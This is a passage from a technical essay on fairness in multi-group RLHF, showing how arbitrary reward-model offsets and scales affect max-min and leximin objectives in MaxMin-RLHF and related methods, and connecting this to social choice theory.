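β·log Σ_y π_ref(y)·e^(Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(y)/β)

In this expression, adding b to all of model 2's scores leaves the policy unchanged for fixed weights, as it would with a single reward model. But it adds b times model 2's weight to the quantity we are minimizing, so a higher offset shifts weight away from model 2.

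In the example, suppose the reference model gives A half the time, a is 4 and b is 0. With β = 0.5, the weight on model 1 is about 0.94 and p is 0.8, the same as without a penalty. With β = 1, even a policy trained on model 1 alone would give A only 73% of the time, so p can't reach 0.8. Model 1 then has all the weight, and p is 0.73.

### Replacing the minimum with a smooth one

Switching abruptly between reward models can make training unstable, so developers may prefer a smooth approximation to the minimum:

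S = −τ·log[(1/n)·Σᵢ e^(−Vᵢ/τ)]

Here n is the number of reward models and τ is a temperature. As τ approaches 0, S approaches the lowest score, and as τ grows, S approaches the average. In between, raising S amounts to raising a weighted sum of the scores, with each model's weight proportional to e^(−Vᵢ/τ). If two models score 1 and 2, the lower one has 52% of the weight at τ = 10, 73% at τ = 1 and more than 99.99% at τ = 0.1.

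These weights depend on the score gap divided by τ, so the temperature is in reward units. If both scores are ten times as large, τ = 1 has the effect that τ = 0.1 had before. A temperature that worked for one set of reward models may therefore give a result closer to a strict minimum for a set trained longer.

Putting the two average scores into S and setting the derivative to zero gives a simple answer for the example:

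p = (a + b − τ·ln a) / (1 + a)

again cut to the range from 0 to 1. With a = 4 and b = 0, p is 0.8 at τ = 0, about 0.52 at τ = 1, about 0.25 at τ = 2, and 0 once τ passes 2.9. The sum rule also picks 0 here, so raising the temperature moves the policy gradually from the max-min choice to the sum's choice. With the scale at 4, these two choices are nearly opposite, and τ decides between them.

In this formula, smoothing does not reduce the effect of the offset, because adding b moves p by b/(1 + a) at any temperature until p reaches 0 or 1. With a KL penalty, a high temperature does reduce the offset's effect. For example, if a = 1, b = 1, β = 1 and the reference model gives A half the time, p is 0.73 under the strict minimum, about 0.6 at τ = 1, and about 0.51 at τ = 10. At that temperature, however, the objective is close to the plain average, so it gives little extra protection to the worst-off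 group.

*Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) studies an equivalent objective, the exponential loss Σᵢ e^(−cVᵢ), where c is 1/τ. It proves that minimizing this loss leaves the lowest score at most τ·log n below the best achievable value. With ten groups and τ = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.23 points, and whether that is small depends on what a point means for the group in question. The second-lowest score has a similar guarantee, but the third-lowest and higher scores can stay far below their leximin values even when τ is small.

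### The minimum for each response or over averages

Instead of taking the minimum over average scores as above, developers can score each response by its lowest reward and train on that score, as Coste and colleagues did with their ensembles. This gives a single reward, so they can use standard training methods without estimating averages or weights. The average of the minimums is never higher than the minimum of the averages, and the two objectives can favour very different policies.

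In the example from Park and colleagues, the responses score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), so their lowest scores are 0, 0 and 1. Training on each response's lowest score always produces the third response, for an average of 1 on both objectives. Training to maximize the lower of the two average scores instead alternates between the first two responses, for an average of 1.5 on both.

Whether to use the lowest score for each response or the minimum over average scores depends on what the reward models represent. If they represent helpfulness and safety, a policy that alternates between useful but dangerous answers and safe but useless ones is bad, so the lowest score for each response is a better guide. If they represent groups of people, alternating between answers that favor different groups may be fair, though a user who sees only one answer might disagree. Mandal and Gan, and Chakraborty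 and colleagues, both take the minimum over averages.

Taking the minimum for each response is more sensitive to offsets than taking the minimum over averages. In the two-response example, A's lowest score is min(1, b) and B's is min(0, a + b). If b is positive, A's lowest score is above 0 and B's is 0, so without a KL penalty the policy always gives A. If b is negative, the policy always gives B. With a = 1 and an offset of 0.1, the minimum for each response gives p = 1, while the minimum over averages gives p = 0.55.

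The separate constant for each prompt also matters more when the minimum is taken for each response than when it is taken over averages. Suppose half the prompts are about cooking and half about tax, and model 1's constants are 50 for cooking and −50 for tax. These constants cancel when model 1's scores are averaged. But if the models otherwise differ by only a few points, model 2 gives the lowest score to every cooking response and model 1 gives the lowest score to every tax response. The first group's preferences then have no effect on the cooking answers, and the second group's have none on the tax answers.

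### What leximin changes

Leximin helps when the lowest-scoring reward model gives all available policies the same score. If we add a third model that scores both responses at −5 to the two-response example, with a = 1 and b = 0 for model 2, then model 3 is always the worst-off. It gives every policy the same score, so max-min without a KL penalty ranks all policies equally. Leximin moves on to the second-lowest score and picks p = 0.5, the best compromise between the first two groups.

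This works only if model 3 is exactly flat. Suppose it scores A slightly differently from B, at −5 + ε.

| ε | p under leximin | Model 1's average | Model 2's average | Model 3's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −5 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −4.999 |

Changing one score by two thousandths of a point reverses the policy. Leximin is discontinuous here because it puts the third group's smallest preference before any gain or loss for the others. The third group has this priority only because of model 3's offset. If a developer added 10 to model 3's scores, they would never be the lowest, and leximin would pick p = 0.5 in all three rows.

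Learned reward models are almost never exactly flat. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.001 means the group chooses A 50.025% of the time. Even with four million comparisons, the standard error would be as large as the difference from an even split. The sign of ε would therefore mostly reflect noise in the data and the training process. Groups whose members choose inconsistently are the most affected, because their reward models have compressed scores.

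With a KL penalty, the small slope leaves the policy almost where it started instead of sending it to an extreme, so a low and nearly flat reward model can block gains for the other groups. If the reference model gives A 10% of the time and β is 1, max-min training with model 3 included leaves p at about 10%. Without model 3, the same training would raise p to 23% and improve the lower of the first two groups' scores.

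Abernethy and colleagues give an example that doesn't need such a low third score. One outcome gives three parties (ε, ε, 1), and another gives them (0, 2/3, 2/3). Leximin ranks the first outcome higher for any positive ε, so one party loses almost two thirds of a point for another to gain ε. A smooth minimum can avoid this. If ε is 0.001 and the policy can mix the two outcomes, the smooth minimum puts about 93% of the probability on the second outcome at τ = 0.1, but only about 10% at τ = 0.01. A developer who uses smoothing to avoid extreme trade-offs therefore has to decide, by choosing τ, how small a gain is too small to count, in units that differ between groups.

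The same researchers prove that an algorithm that solves leximin one place at a time is stable when the achievable scores are mixtures of finitely many outcomes. Stable here means that solving each step precisely enough brings the result as close as we like to the true leximin solution. The guarantee assumes fixed scores, so it doesn't protect against small errors in them, even in the three-model example, which satisfies its conditions.

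Because exact leximin solutions are often too hard to compute, researchers also define approximate leximin. Hartman and colleagues consider a policy close enough if leximin ranks its scores at least as high as every other policy's scores multiplied by a factor such as 0.9. In their example with four outcomes, (10, 10, 100) is the leximin solution, and (8, 1000, 1000) fails the test because 8 is below 0.9 × 10 = 9. But multiplying scores by 0.9 makes sense only if zero has a fixed meaning. Adding 10 to every score leaves the leximin ranking unchanged and turns the two outcomes into (20, 20, 110) and (18, 1010, 1010). The second outcome now passes, because its lowest score equals 0.9 × 20 = 18 and its next lowest is above 18.

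## MaxMin-RLHF and the systems that followed it

MaxMin-RLHF compares raw scores from different reward models at every round of policy training. Chakraborty and colleagues describe no step that shifts or rescales the scores first, in either the paper or its appendices, though an implementation could include one.

### Finding the groups and serving the lowest

The method takes comparisons that record which annotator made each choice, and the developer sets the number of groups in advance. It then infers who belongs to which group using expectation-maximization, which alternates between sorting the data into groups and refitting the models.

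In the sorting step, the algorithm computes, for each annotator, the probability that each reward model gives to all of that person's recorded choices together. Suppose an annotator made three choices. If model 1 gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 (a product of 0.50) and model 2 gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 (a product of 0.12), the annotator joins model 1's group. The assignment is "hard", meaning that each person belongs wholly to one group. In the refitting step, each reward model trains on its own annotators' comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The algorithm repeats the two steps until it converges.

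Score scales affect how annotators are sorted into groups, but offsets don't, because the choice probabilities depend only on score differences. For example, if two models rank all responses identically, but one has gaps of 2.0 points and the other has gaps of 0.4, an annotator who picks the higher-ranked response in six comparisons out of ten makes choices that are about 13 times as probable under the second model. Annotators with the same tastes can therefore be put in different groups because some choose more consistently than others, and the less consistent group ends up with more compressed scores.

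In each round of policy training, one line of the algorithm selects the group whose reward model gives the current policy π the lowest average score:

u_min = argminᵤ Vᵤ(π)

The free constants enter at this line, and permanent dominance can arise here. The algorithm then uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy moves at each step, to raise the selected group's average score minus β times the KL penalty.

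### What the experiments measured

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Four fifths of the preference data came from a simulated group that liked positive reviews, and one fifth came from a simulated group that liked short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority group wanted. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

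This is some evidence against permanent dominance in that run, since a policy trained on the sentiment model alone would have had little reason to shorten its reviews. But it is a weak test of comparability. The first group hardly cared about length and the second hardly cared about sentiment, so a short, positive review suited both. When one response is nearly ideal for both groups, max-min will lead to it under many different normalizations.

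The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and created sharper conflicts by having GPT-4 simulate annotators with opposite preferences. Three pairs of groups disagreed about whether answers should be understandable to a primary school pupil or only to a PhD student, concise or very informative, and friendly or unfriendly. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. Expectation-maximization assigned every user to the correct group by the fourth iteration. GPT-4 then compared each trained policy's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 test prompts, judging from each group's point of view. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained policy won.

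| Group's preference | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward model, groups 1:1 | Single reward model, groups 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school level | 57.50 | 56.00 | 55.11 |
| PhD level | 60.00 | 51.97 | 45.08 |
| Concise | 54.50 | 53.73 | 53.96 |
| Informative | 56.00 | 54.00 | 45.98 |
| Friendly | 57.78 | 55.85 | 56.00 |
| Unfriendly | 55.56 | 52.62 | 45.00 |

The contrast with the last column is striking, but it seems to reflect a difference in training data as well as in method. Chakraborty and colleagues describe their group reward models as learned from an even mix of users, while the single reward model in the last column was trained on ten users of one kind for every user of the other. The 1:1 column is the fairer comparison, and MaxMin-RLHF still wins in all six rows, by between 0.8 and 8.0 points. If each of the 50 prompts gave one comparison, a win rate near 50% would have a standard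 error of about 7 points, so most of the individual gaps could be chance, though their consistent direction is some evidence of a real advantage.

Win rates are easier to compare across groups than reward scores, because a rate of 50% means "no better than the original model" for both groups, whatever constants their reward models include. The training algorithm, however, raises the lowest average reward, not the lowest win rate. In the first pair, the group that wanted primary school answers was worst-off by win rate, at 57.50%. The paper gives neither the groups' average rewards nor the number of rounds in which each group was lowest, so it is unknown whether the algorithm also treated that group as worst-off.

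In the theoretical part of the paper, Chakraborty and colleagues use another measure, a group's alignment gap. It is the best objective value any policy could reach under the group's reward model minus the value the trained policy reaches, with the KL penalty included in both. The gap is a regret, so adding a constant to the group's scores doesn't change it. They prove a lower bound on the gap for a policy trained on one pooled reward model. The bound grows as the group's share of the data shrinks and as its preferences move away from everyone else's.

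MaxMin-RLHF measures the harm as a regret but then maximizes the lowest score, which is a different objective. In the two-response example with a scale of 1, adding 1 to the second group's scores makes max-min always choose response A. Ignoring the KL penalty, the first group's gap is then 0 and the second group's is 1, the largest it can be, so the objective neglects a group in the way the theorem describes.

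One step of the proof also depends on the constants. It replaces the difference between two policies' log-probabilities with the difference between their rewards divided by β, and omits the normalizing term that makes each policy's probabilities add up to 1. Adding 100 to a group's rewards would change that reward difference but not the policy or the gap. The step therefore works only if the constants have already been fixed some other way.

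### Three options and one added point

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (*Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, 2024) study the same problem theoretically, with the groups (which they call parties) known in advance. Their motivating example has three options and two equally large parties.

| Option | Party 1 | Party 2 | Lowest | Party 2 plus 1 | New lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
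| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If a developer pools the two parties' comparisons, the preferences cancel and the data don't favour any of the three options. If the developer learns each party's rewards separately and maximizes the lower one, the choice is B, the compromise. The last two columns are not in the original example. Adding 1 to all of party 2's scores changes none of its choice probabilities, but max-min then picks A, party 2's least favourite. Max-min switches to A once the added constant exceeds 1/2, and subtracting more than 1/2 makes it pick C.

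The example's second weakness is that Zhong and colleagues restrict this part of their theory to deterministic policies, which always give the same response to a given prompt. A policy that gives A half the time and C the other half would average 1/2 for each party and tie with B. Whether B is better than a coin toss between A and C depends on whether people mind the randomness, which the scores don't measure.

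Their formal model does fix a constant. Each party's reward is

R(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y) + C₀

where φ(x, y) is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, and θ is the party's own list of weights. The length of θ is at most B and the length of φ at most L, so every score lies between C₀ − BL and C₀ + BL. They require C₀ to exceed BL, which makes all the scores positive, as Nash welfare needs. They acknowledge that C₀ cancels from every comparison, that another value might change which policy is best, and that their guarantees hold only for the chosen one.

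That warning matters for Nash welfare. Suppose one response scores 3 and 0 for two parties and another scores 1 and 1. The products are 0 and 1, so Nash welfare prefers the second response. Adding 2 to every score makes the products 10 and 9, which reverses the choice. The max-min choice stays the same, because adding the same constant for every party raises each policy's lowest score equally. Adding a different constant for each party can change it, as in the table, but the model's assumptions exclude that case.

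A tighter bound would not help either. Suppose party 2 scores options A, B and C at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, while party 1 keeps its scores of 1, 1/2 and 0. All six scores lie between 0 and 1, and both parties rank the options as before. The lowest scores are now 0.8 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, so max-min picks A. A bound limits the size of an offset, but it does not ensure that a score of 0.8 means the same thing for both parties.

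The training method of Zhong and colleagues adds a further influence on who counts as worst-off. For each party, they collect all the weights θ that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best estimate, and they score a policy by the least favourable of these. For a policy whose average embedding is v, this subtracts roughly

Γ·√(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

from the party's score. Here Γ sets how wide the net is, and Σ measures how much the embeddings of the compared responses differed from each other in that party's data. In one dimension, with v = 1 and Γ = 0.1, a party whose Σ is 1 loses 0.1 points, and a party whose Σ is 0.04 loses 0.5. The purpose is to stop the policy from relying on poorly supported estimates, which is sensible for each party separately. Under max-min, it also means that a party can become the worst-off because its annotators happened to compare very similar responses.

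They prove that the learned policy's lowest true value approaches the best achievable one as the number of comparisons n grows, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. The guarantee takes the scale and zero of the true rewards as given. So does their simulation, in which they set the rewards of all 24 simulated parties. In that simulation, a policy trained for Nash welfare did better than a pooled baseline even when judged by the lowest party's value.

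Zhong and colleagues also cite work by Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025) showing that people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under rules like these. One way is to change the scale of their scores. In the two-response example with no offset, if the second group's members choose their preferred response in 73% of comparisons, their score gap is 1 and max-min gives them that response half the time. If they answered more carelessly and chose it only 56% of the time, the gap would shrink to 0.25 and max-min would give them that response 80% of the time. If zero were set at each group's better response instead, answering carelessly would get them their preferred response less often.

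Zhong and colleagues use no reward model when a single score cannot represent the preferences, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They use each party's preference margin instead, which is twice the probability of choosing one response over another, minus 1. Margins run from −1 to 1 and contain no free constant. The method averages them across the parties and looks for a von Neumann winner, a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. But averaging does not protect the worst-off party. In the three-option example every average margin is zero, so always choosing A is a von Neumann winner, and so is always choosing B.

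### When the minority shrinks

The Tulu2-7B experiment used an even mix of users, so it did not test what happens when the lowest-scoring group also has the least data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups' scores came close to parity only when the minority share reached about 20%.

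Their remedy is to write each group's weights as θᵤ = B·wᵤ, where all groups share the matrix B and each group u has its own short vector wᵤ. The network then has one shared linear layer followed by a small output layer per group. All the comparisons help to fit B, so the bound on the estimation error shrinks with the size of the whole data set, whereas under separate models it shrinks only with the size of the group's own data. With 10,000 comparisons, 100 of them from a minority group, the factor 1/√N is 0.01 for the whole data set and 0.1 for the minority alone.

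Mukherjee and colleagues directly address whether rewards can be compared across groups with separate constants, which neither of the earlier papers does. They note that preference comparisons determine each group's reward only up to its own constant, and argue that rewards can be compared across groups if they are required to be linear in a shared embedding. This is correct in the narrow sense that every score has one definite value if the data vary enough to determine θᵤ and the formula has no separate constant.

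However, the value depends on the embedding's origin. Suppose group 1's weights are (1, 0), group 2's are (0, 1), and responses A and B have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Group 1 scores them 1 and 0, group 2 scores them 0 and 1, and max-min picks each response half the time. Adding (0, 1) to every embedding leaves the differences between embeddings unchanged, so the comparison probabilities and the fitted weights stay the same. But group 2 now scores A at 1 and B at 2, and max-min always picks A. Nothing about a language model's internal representation makes one origin the right one. Mukherjee and colleagues remark that earlier work shifts the values by a fixed vector and that their results still hold with such a shift. That is plausible for their results on one group at a time, where the shift cancels, but the shift can change which group has the lowest value.

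The network may reintroduce the constant, because linear layers often include a bias, a number added to the output. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between rewards, so it gives the output layer's bias no gradient, and the bias keeps its initial value unless something else changes it.

The free constant also affects a lemma in the same paper. The lemma states that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy, proportional to π_ref·e^(r/β), has the highest entropy, meaning it spreads its probability most evenly. Adding a constant to a group's rewards leaves that policy unchanged but can make the group the worst off or the best off. For example, let group 1 score A and B at 1 and 0 and group 2 score them at −5 and −1. With β = 1 and a reference model that picks A and B equally often, group 1's ideal policy picks A 73% of the time and group 2's picks B 98% of the time.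 By the lemma, group 1 would be the worst off, although group 2 has the lower score under every policy. The lemma must therefore need some condition on the level of the scores. The researchers use it to calculate how much extra data max-min needs to identify the worst-off group, and find that the amount grows with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in entropy between that group and another.

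Like Zhong and colleagues, they subtract a penalty for uncertainty, but theirs uses the whole data set's embeddings and is the same for every group at a given policy, so it can't change which group is lowest. The algorithm then trains on that group's reward model with PPO or with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and judges each one relative to the others, so the selected model's offset has no effect on the update. Offsets still affect which model is selected, because that choice depends on the raw averages.

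### What SharedRep-RLHF measured

In the new film-review tests, the majority liked short reviews and the minority gave 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated "gold scores" for the results using the formulas that had generated the simulated preferences. With a 1% minority, the minority's average gold score was 0.59 under MaxMin-RLHF and 0.69 under SharedRep-RLHF. With a 20% minority, the scores were 0.67 and 0.72. A max-min policy trained directly on the gold scores reached 0.81.

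The second task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both groups gave 20% weight to correct answers. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, while the minority gave it to Socratic explanations, which use guiding questions. The preprint of *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) also includes the majority's results. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each policy's response earned a higher gold score than the response of the policy trained on gold scores.

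| Minority share | MaxMin-RLHF, minority | MaxMin-RLHF, majority | SharedRep-RLHF, minority | SharedRep-RLHF, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.92 | 1.91 | 29.72 | 7.25 |
| 5% | 4.93 | 30.42 | 25.32 | 9.50 |
| 10% | 11.43 | 4.69 | 28.90 | 8.15 |
| 15% | 30.52 | 10.42 | 24.92 | 7.86 |
| 20% | 31.65 | 3.18 | 22.76 | 8.20 |

SharedRep-RLHF serves the minority better than MaxMin-RLHF at minority shares of up to 10%, while MaxMin-RLHF does better at 15% and 20%. The researchers attribute MaxMin-RLHF's poor results at low shares to inaccurate reward models. With a 5% minority, the MaxMin-RLHF policy served the majority and nearly ignored the minority, but with a 1% minority it did the reverse. Inaccurate reward models would explain a steady decline as the minority data shrink, but that does not obviously explain this reversal.

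We would expect this see-saw if each run's reward models had arbitrary constants and the model with the lower rewards determined the training objective. The two SharedRep-RLHF columns are much steadier, perhaps because output layers that share all the layers beneath them tend to produce rewards at similar levels. This explanation is a guess, since ordinary variation between training runs could produce the same pattern and the researchers don't report which reward model was lowest.

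The training controls the scales no better than the offsets. The researchers label each pair by comparing gold scores, so no label noise limits the gaps the reward models learn. Training lasts three epochs (passes through the data), so a separate reward model for a 1% minority takes far fewer steps than the majority's, and its scores may well stay closer together. Shrinking the minority could then affect the max-min choice by changing the scale of its scores as well as their accuracy.

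The gold scores also depend on normalization. Mukherjee and colleagues normalize response length and the Socratic score before weighting them, which puts the components on similar ranges, but the formula determines how short an answer must be to earn 0.5 for brevity. A policy that maximizes the lowest gold score therefore depends on that formula, as do all the win rates measured against that policy.

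### Half a point of harmlessness

The preprint also includes a test on dialogue, in which Mukherjee and colleagues simulated a majority that gave 70% weight to harmlessness and 30% to helpfulness, and a minority that cared only about helpfulness. Two existing reward models, one for each quality, supplied the gold scores. The researchers describe this as a setting where the group with the least data is not the group with the lowest reward, because the majority's average raw score was negative in all their experiments and the minority's was positive.

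Their results are less clear-cut. The majority's average was negative for all four trained policies, but the minority's was also negative for three of them. Under the policy trained on gold scores, the minority had the lower average, at 0.032 compared with 0.442 for the majority.

A negative average from a learned reward model doesn't show how well off anyone is. For example, adding half a point to every score from the harmlessness model raises the scores of both responses in each pair equally, so the preference labels don't change. But it raises the majority's gold scores by 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and leaves the minority's unchanged.

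| Policy and minority share | Minority average | Majority average | Majority average after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF, 1% | −0.038 | −0.119 | 0.231 |
| SharedRep-RLHF, 1% | 0.017 | −0.329 | 0.021 |
| MaxMin-RLHF, 10% | −0.057 | −0.221 | 0.129 |
| SharedRep-RLHF, 10% | −0.030 | −0.244 | 0.106 |

The lower group in every row is the majority before the shift and the minority after it. The researchers don't describe rescaling the two reward models. The ablations they report, which rerun the method with one setting changed, vary only the number of columns in the shared matrix B, so they don't show how much the results depend on normalization. SharedRep-RLHF and MaxMin-RLHF differed little in this test anyway, with win rates within two percentage points of each other for both groups.

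### A worst-group rule on the preference loss

Some later methods avoid reward models. Group Robust Preference Optimization (Ramesh et al., 2024), which Mukherjee and colleagues cite as follow-up work, trains the policy directly on the comparisons and prioritizes the group with the highest loss. This kind of loss uses only differences between the two responses in a pair, so a group's free constant cancels out.

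A different bias replaces it, in favor of groups whose choices are more evenly split. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, if a group chooses the same response in 98% of comparisons, the lowest possible average loss on that pair is about 0.10. If a group splits 60% to 40%, it is about 0.67. A policy that fitted both groups perfectly would still have a higher loss on the second, so a worst-group rule would keep prioritizing that group even though its loss could fall no further.

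## What must be comparable for a worst-off rule to make sense

Economists faced a similar problem long before reward models existed. They wanted to rank public policies by how well off each person would be, but they had no agreed zero for a person's scale of well-being and no way to match one person's unit to another's. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences or interests into one ranking, contains exact results on which comparisons max-min, leximin and the sum rule need.

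### Invariance to changes of scale

Kenneth Arrow founded social choice theory in 1951 with a theorem about rules that combine people's separate rankings of some options into a single ranking. His framework included only each person's order of preference. In 1970, Amartya Sen added a welfare function for each person, which assigns every option a number for how well off that person would be. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970), he observed that earlier writers had considered only two extremes, welfare that was fully comparable between people and welfare that was not comparable at all.

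Numbers can suggest comparisons that the facts don't support. Temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 in Fahrenheit. The second is warmer on both scales, but it is "twice as warm" only in Celsius. To avoid this problem, social choice theorists list the changes to the numbers that leave the underlying facts the same, and require a rule to rank the options the same way before and after any of these changes. They call this requirement invariance. *On Weights and Measures* (Sen, 1977) described such conditions as making some types of information "inadmissible". Allowing more changes leaves a rule with less information to use.

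The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes several kinds of comparison, including level and unit comparisons. Level comparisons concern whether one person under one option is at least as well off as another person under the same or another option. Unit comparisons concern how one person's gain or loss from a change compares with another's. Max-min requires level comparisons to find the worst-off person, while the sum rule requires unit comparisons to weigh gains against losses.

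The table lists five sets of allowed changes, drawing on d'Aspremont and Gevers's *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977) and Blackorby and Bossert's *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2004). The last two columns show whether a rule always gives the same ranking after such a change.

| Changes that leave the information the same | Comparable across people | Sum | Max-min and leximin |
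|---|---|---|---|
| A separate increasing transformation for each person | Neither levels nor gains | No | No |
| A separate scale and offset for each person | Neither levels nor gains | No | No |
| One scale for everyone, a separate offset for each person | Gains | Yes | No |
| One increasing transformation for everyone | Levels | No | Yes |
| One scale and one offset for everyone | Levels and gains | Yes | Yes |

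Dictatorship, which always follows one named person's ranking, would get a "yes" in every row because none of these changes alters that person's ranking.

Max-min fails when each person has a separate scale, as an example with two people and two options shows. Suppose option X gives the two people 1 and 3, and option Y gives them 2 and 2. The lowest numbers are 1 and 2, so max-min picks Y. If we divide all of person 2's numbers by 4, X gives (1, 0.75) and Y gives (2, 0.5). The lowest numbers are now 0.75 and 0.5, so max-min picks X. The choice changes even though person 2 prefers X to Y by the same ratio before and after the division.

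A separate offset can also reverse the choice, as the earlier two-response example showed.

A change that everyone shares does no harm. Let φ be any strictly increasing function, and apply it to every person's number under every option. If m is the lowest number in a list, then φ(m) is at most φ(u) for every other number u in the list, so

min φ(uᵢ) = φ(min uᵢ)

Because φ is strictly increasing, the new lowest number is φ of the old one, the option with the higher lowest number still has it, and ties remain ties. The proof for leximin is similar. Since φ preserves order, the k-th lowest number in the new list is φ of the k-th lowest in the old one. Two sorted lists therefore first differ at the same place as before, and the same list has the higher number there.

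The sum rule doesn't have this property. It ranks (0, 9) above (4, 4), but if we take the square root of every number, the options become (0, 3) and (2, 2), which reverses the order. Max-min picks the second option both times.

d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that a common zero with separate units is no better than separate scales and offsets. In their version, each person may have a separate scale, and everyone's numbers may move by one shared offset. Suppose we add 1 to both people's numbers, triple person 2's, and subtract 1 from both. Person 1's numbers are back where they started, while person 2's have gone from u to 3u + 2. A rule unaffected by each of these steps is also unaffected by their combination, which gives person 2 a separate offset. This argument requires that the shared zero can move. A fixed zero, such as a level of well-being with an agreed meaning, provides more information.

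### Why separate scales leave only a dictator

Arrow's theorem, restated for welfare numbers, applies when there are at least three options. It says that no rule can meet all of the following conditions if each person's numbers may undergo a separate increasing transformation:

- The rule works for every possible set of numbers (unrestricted domain).
- It produces a complete ranking without cycles.
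- If everyone is better off under X than under Y, X ranks higher (weak Pareto).
- The ranking of X and Y depends only on people's numbers for X and Y (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single person's strict preferences always prevail (non-dictatorship).

Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still applies when each person's utilities have a separate, arbitrary scale and offset. Such utilities preserve facts such as "the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C", but independence prevents a rule from using them. When the rule compares two options, it can use only two numbers per person, and two numbers have only one gap. Blackorby and Bossert give the short proof. Any increasing transformation of two numbers has the same effect on them as some scale and offset. For example, a function that takes 1 to 0 and 3 to 100 acts on those two numbers exactly like 50u − 50.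 A rule that is unaffected by changing each person's scale and offset can therefore use only which of that person's two numbers is higher, so Arrow's theorem applies.

The conflict arises even with two people. Suppose a rule depends only on the numbers and satisfies anonymity, which means that swapping the two people's numbers makes no difference. Then (1, 2) and (2, 1) rank equally. Changing person 1's numbers from u to 3u − 3 turns these options into (0, 2) and (3, 1), which must still rank equally by invariance. By anonymity, (3, 1) also ranks equally with (1, 3). So (0, 2) ranks equally with (1, 3), which contradicts weak Pareto because both people are better off under (1, 3).

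Without anonymity, which excludes dictatorships, they are the only rules that satisfy continuity, weak Pareto and invariance to separate scales and offsets, as Blackorby and Bossert state. Continuity means that small changes in the numbers don't cause jumps in the ranking.

Max-min isn't a dictatorship in this sense, because it follows whichever group is in the lowest position. But if one reward model's group is always in that position, max-min gives the same result as a dictatorship by that group.

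### How leximin follows from a judgement about two people

One condition of fairness between two people, together with three milder conditions, is enough to derive leximin. The economist Peter Hammond devised the fairness condition, now known as Hammond equity. Suppose that X and Y differ for only two people, and that one of them is worse off than the other under both options. If they disagree about which option is better, the rule must side with the worse-off person. d'Aspremont and Gevers, who credit Hammond with the argument, prove that leximin is the only rule that satisfies Hammond equity and three other conditions:

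- Anonymity.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Strong Pareto, under which an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks strictly higher.

Comparing (1, 9, 9) with (2, 3, 3) shows how the proof works. Raising person 1 to 1.4 and lowering person 2 to 2.8 gives (1.4, 2.8, 9), which equity ranks higher than (1, 9, 9) because person 1 is still the worse-off of the two. Raising person 1 to 1.8 and lowering person 3 to 2.8 gives (1.8, 2.8, 2.8), which equity ranks higher again. Everyone is better off under (2, 3, 3) than under (1.8, 2.8, 2.8), so strong Pareto ranks (2, 3, 3) higher still. So (2, 3, 3) ranks above (1, 9, 9), as it does under leximin. Anonymity extends the argument to cases where different people are worst-off under the two options.

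With a hundred groups, ninety-nine steps of this kind followed by one use of strong Pareto lead to the earlier verdict that all hundred scoring 1.01 is better than ninety-nine scoring 10 and one scoring 1. Hammond (1979) proves a general version in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, in which a standard of equity that holds whenever all but two people are indifferent must hold for every choice. Anyone who rejects the verdict about the hundred groups therefore has to reject one of the four conditions. The most plausible one to reject is probably Hammond equity, because it requires putting the worse-off person's gain, however small, ahead of the better-off person's loss, however large.

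A second theorem by d'Aspremont and Gevers explains this extremism. It drops Hammond equity and assumes instead that only levels are comparable, so applying the same increasing transformation to everyone's numbers must not change the rule's ranking. Suppose Y gives two people (1, 10) and X gives them (2, 3). In a move from Y to X, the worse-off person gains 1 and the better-off person loses 7. A shared increasing transformation can turn 1, 2, 3 and 10 into 1, 9, 10 and 11. Y then gives (1, 11) and X gives (9, 10), so the worse-off person gains 8 and the better-off person loses 1.

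The rule has to give the same answer in both cases, so it can't depend on the sizes of the gain and the loss. If it also satisfies anonymity, independence, strong Pareto and a separability condition, it must either always favour the worse-off person in such conflicts or always favour the better-off person. Leximin is the first kind of rule and leximax is the second, so excluding leximax leaves only leximin.

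The separability condition says that people whose welfare is the same under every option should not affect the ranking. Leximin satisfies this condition, but plain max-min violates it. In the earlier example, the third reward model gave every policy −5, which made all policies tie under max-min even though that model's group had no stake in the choice.

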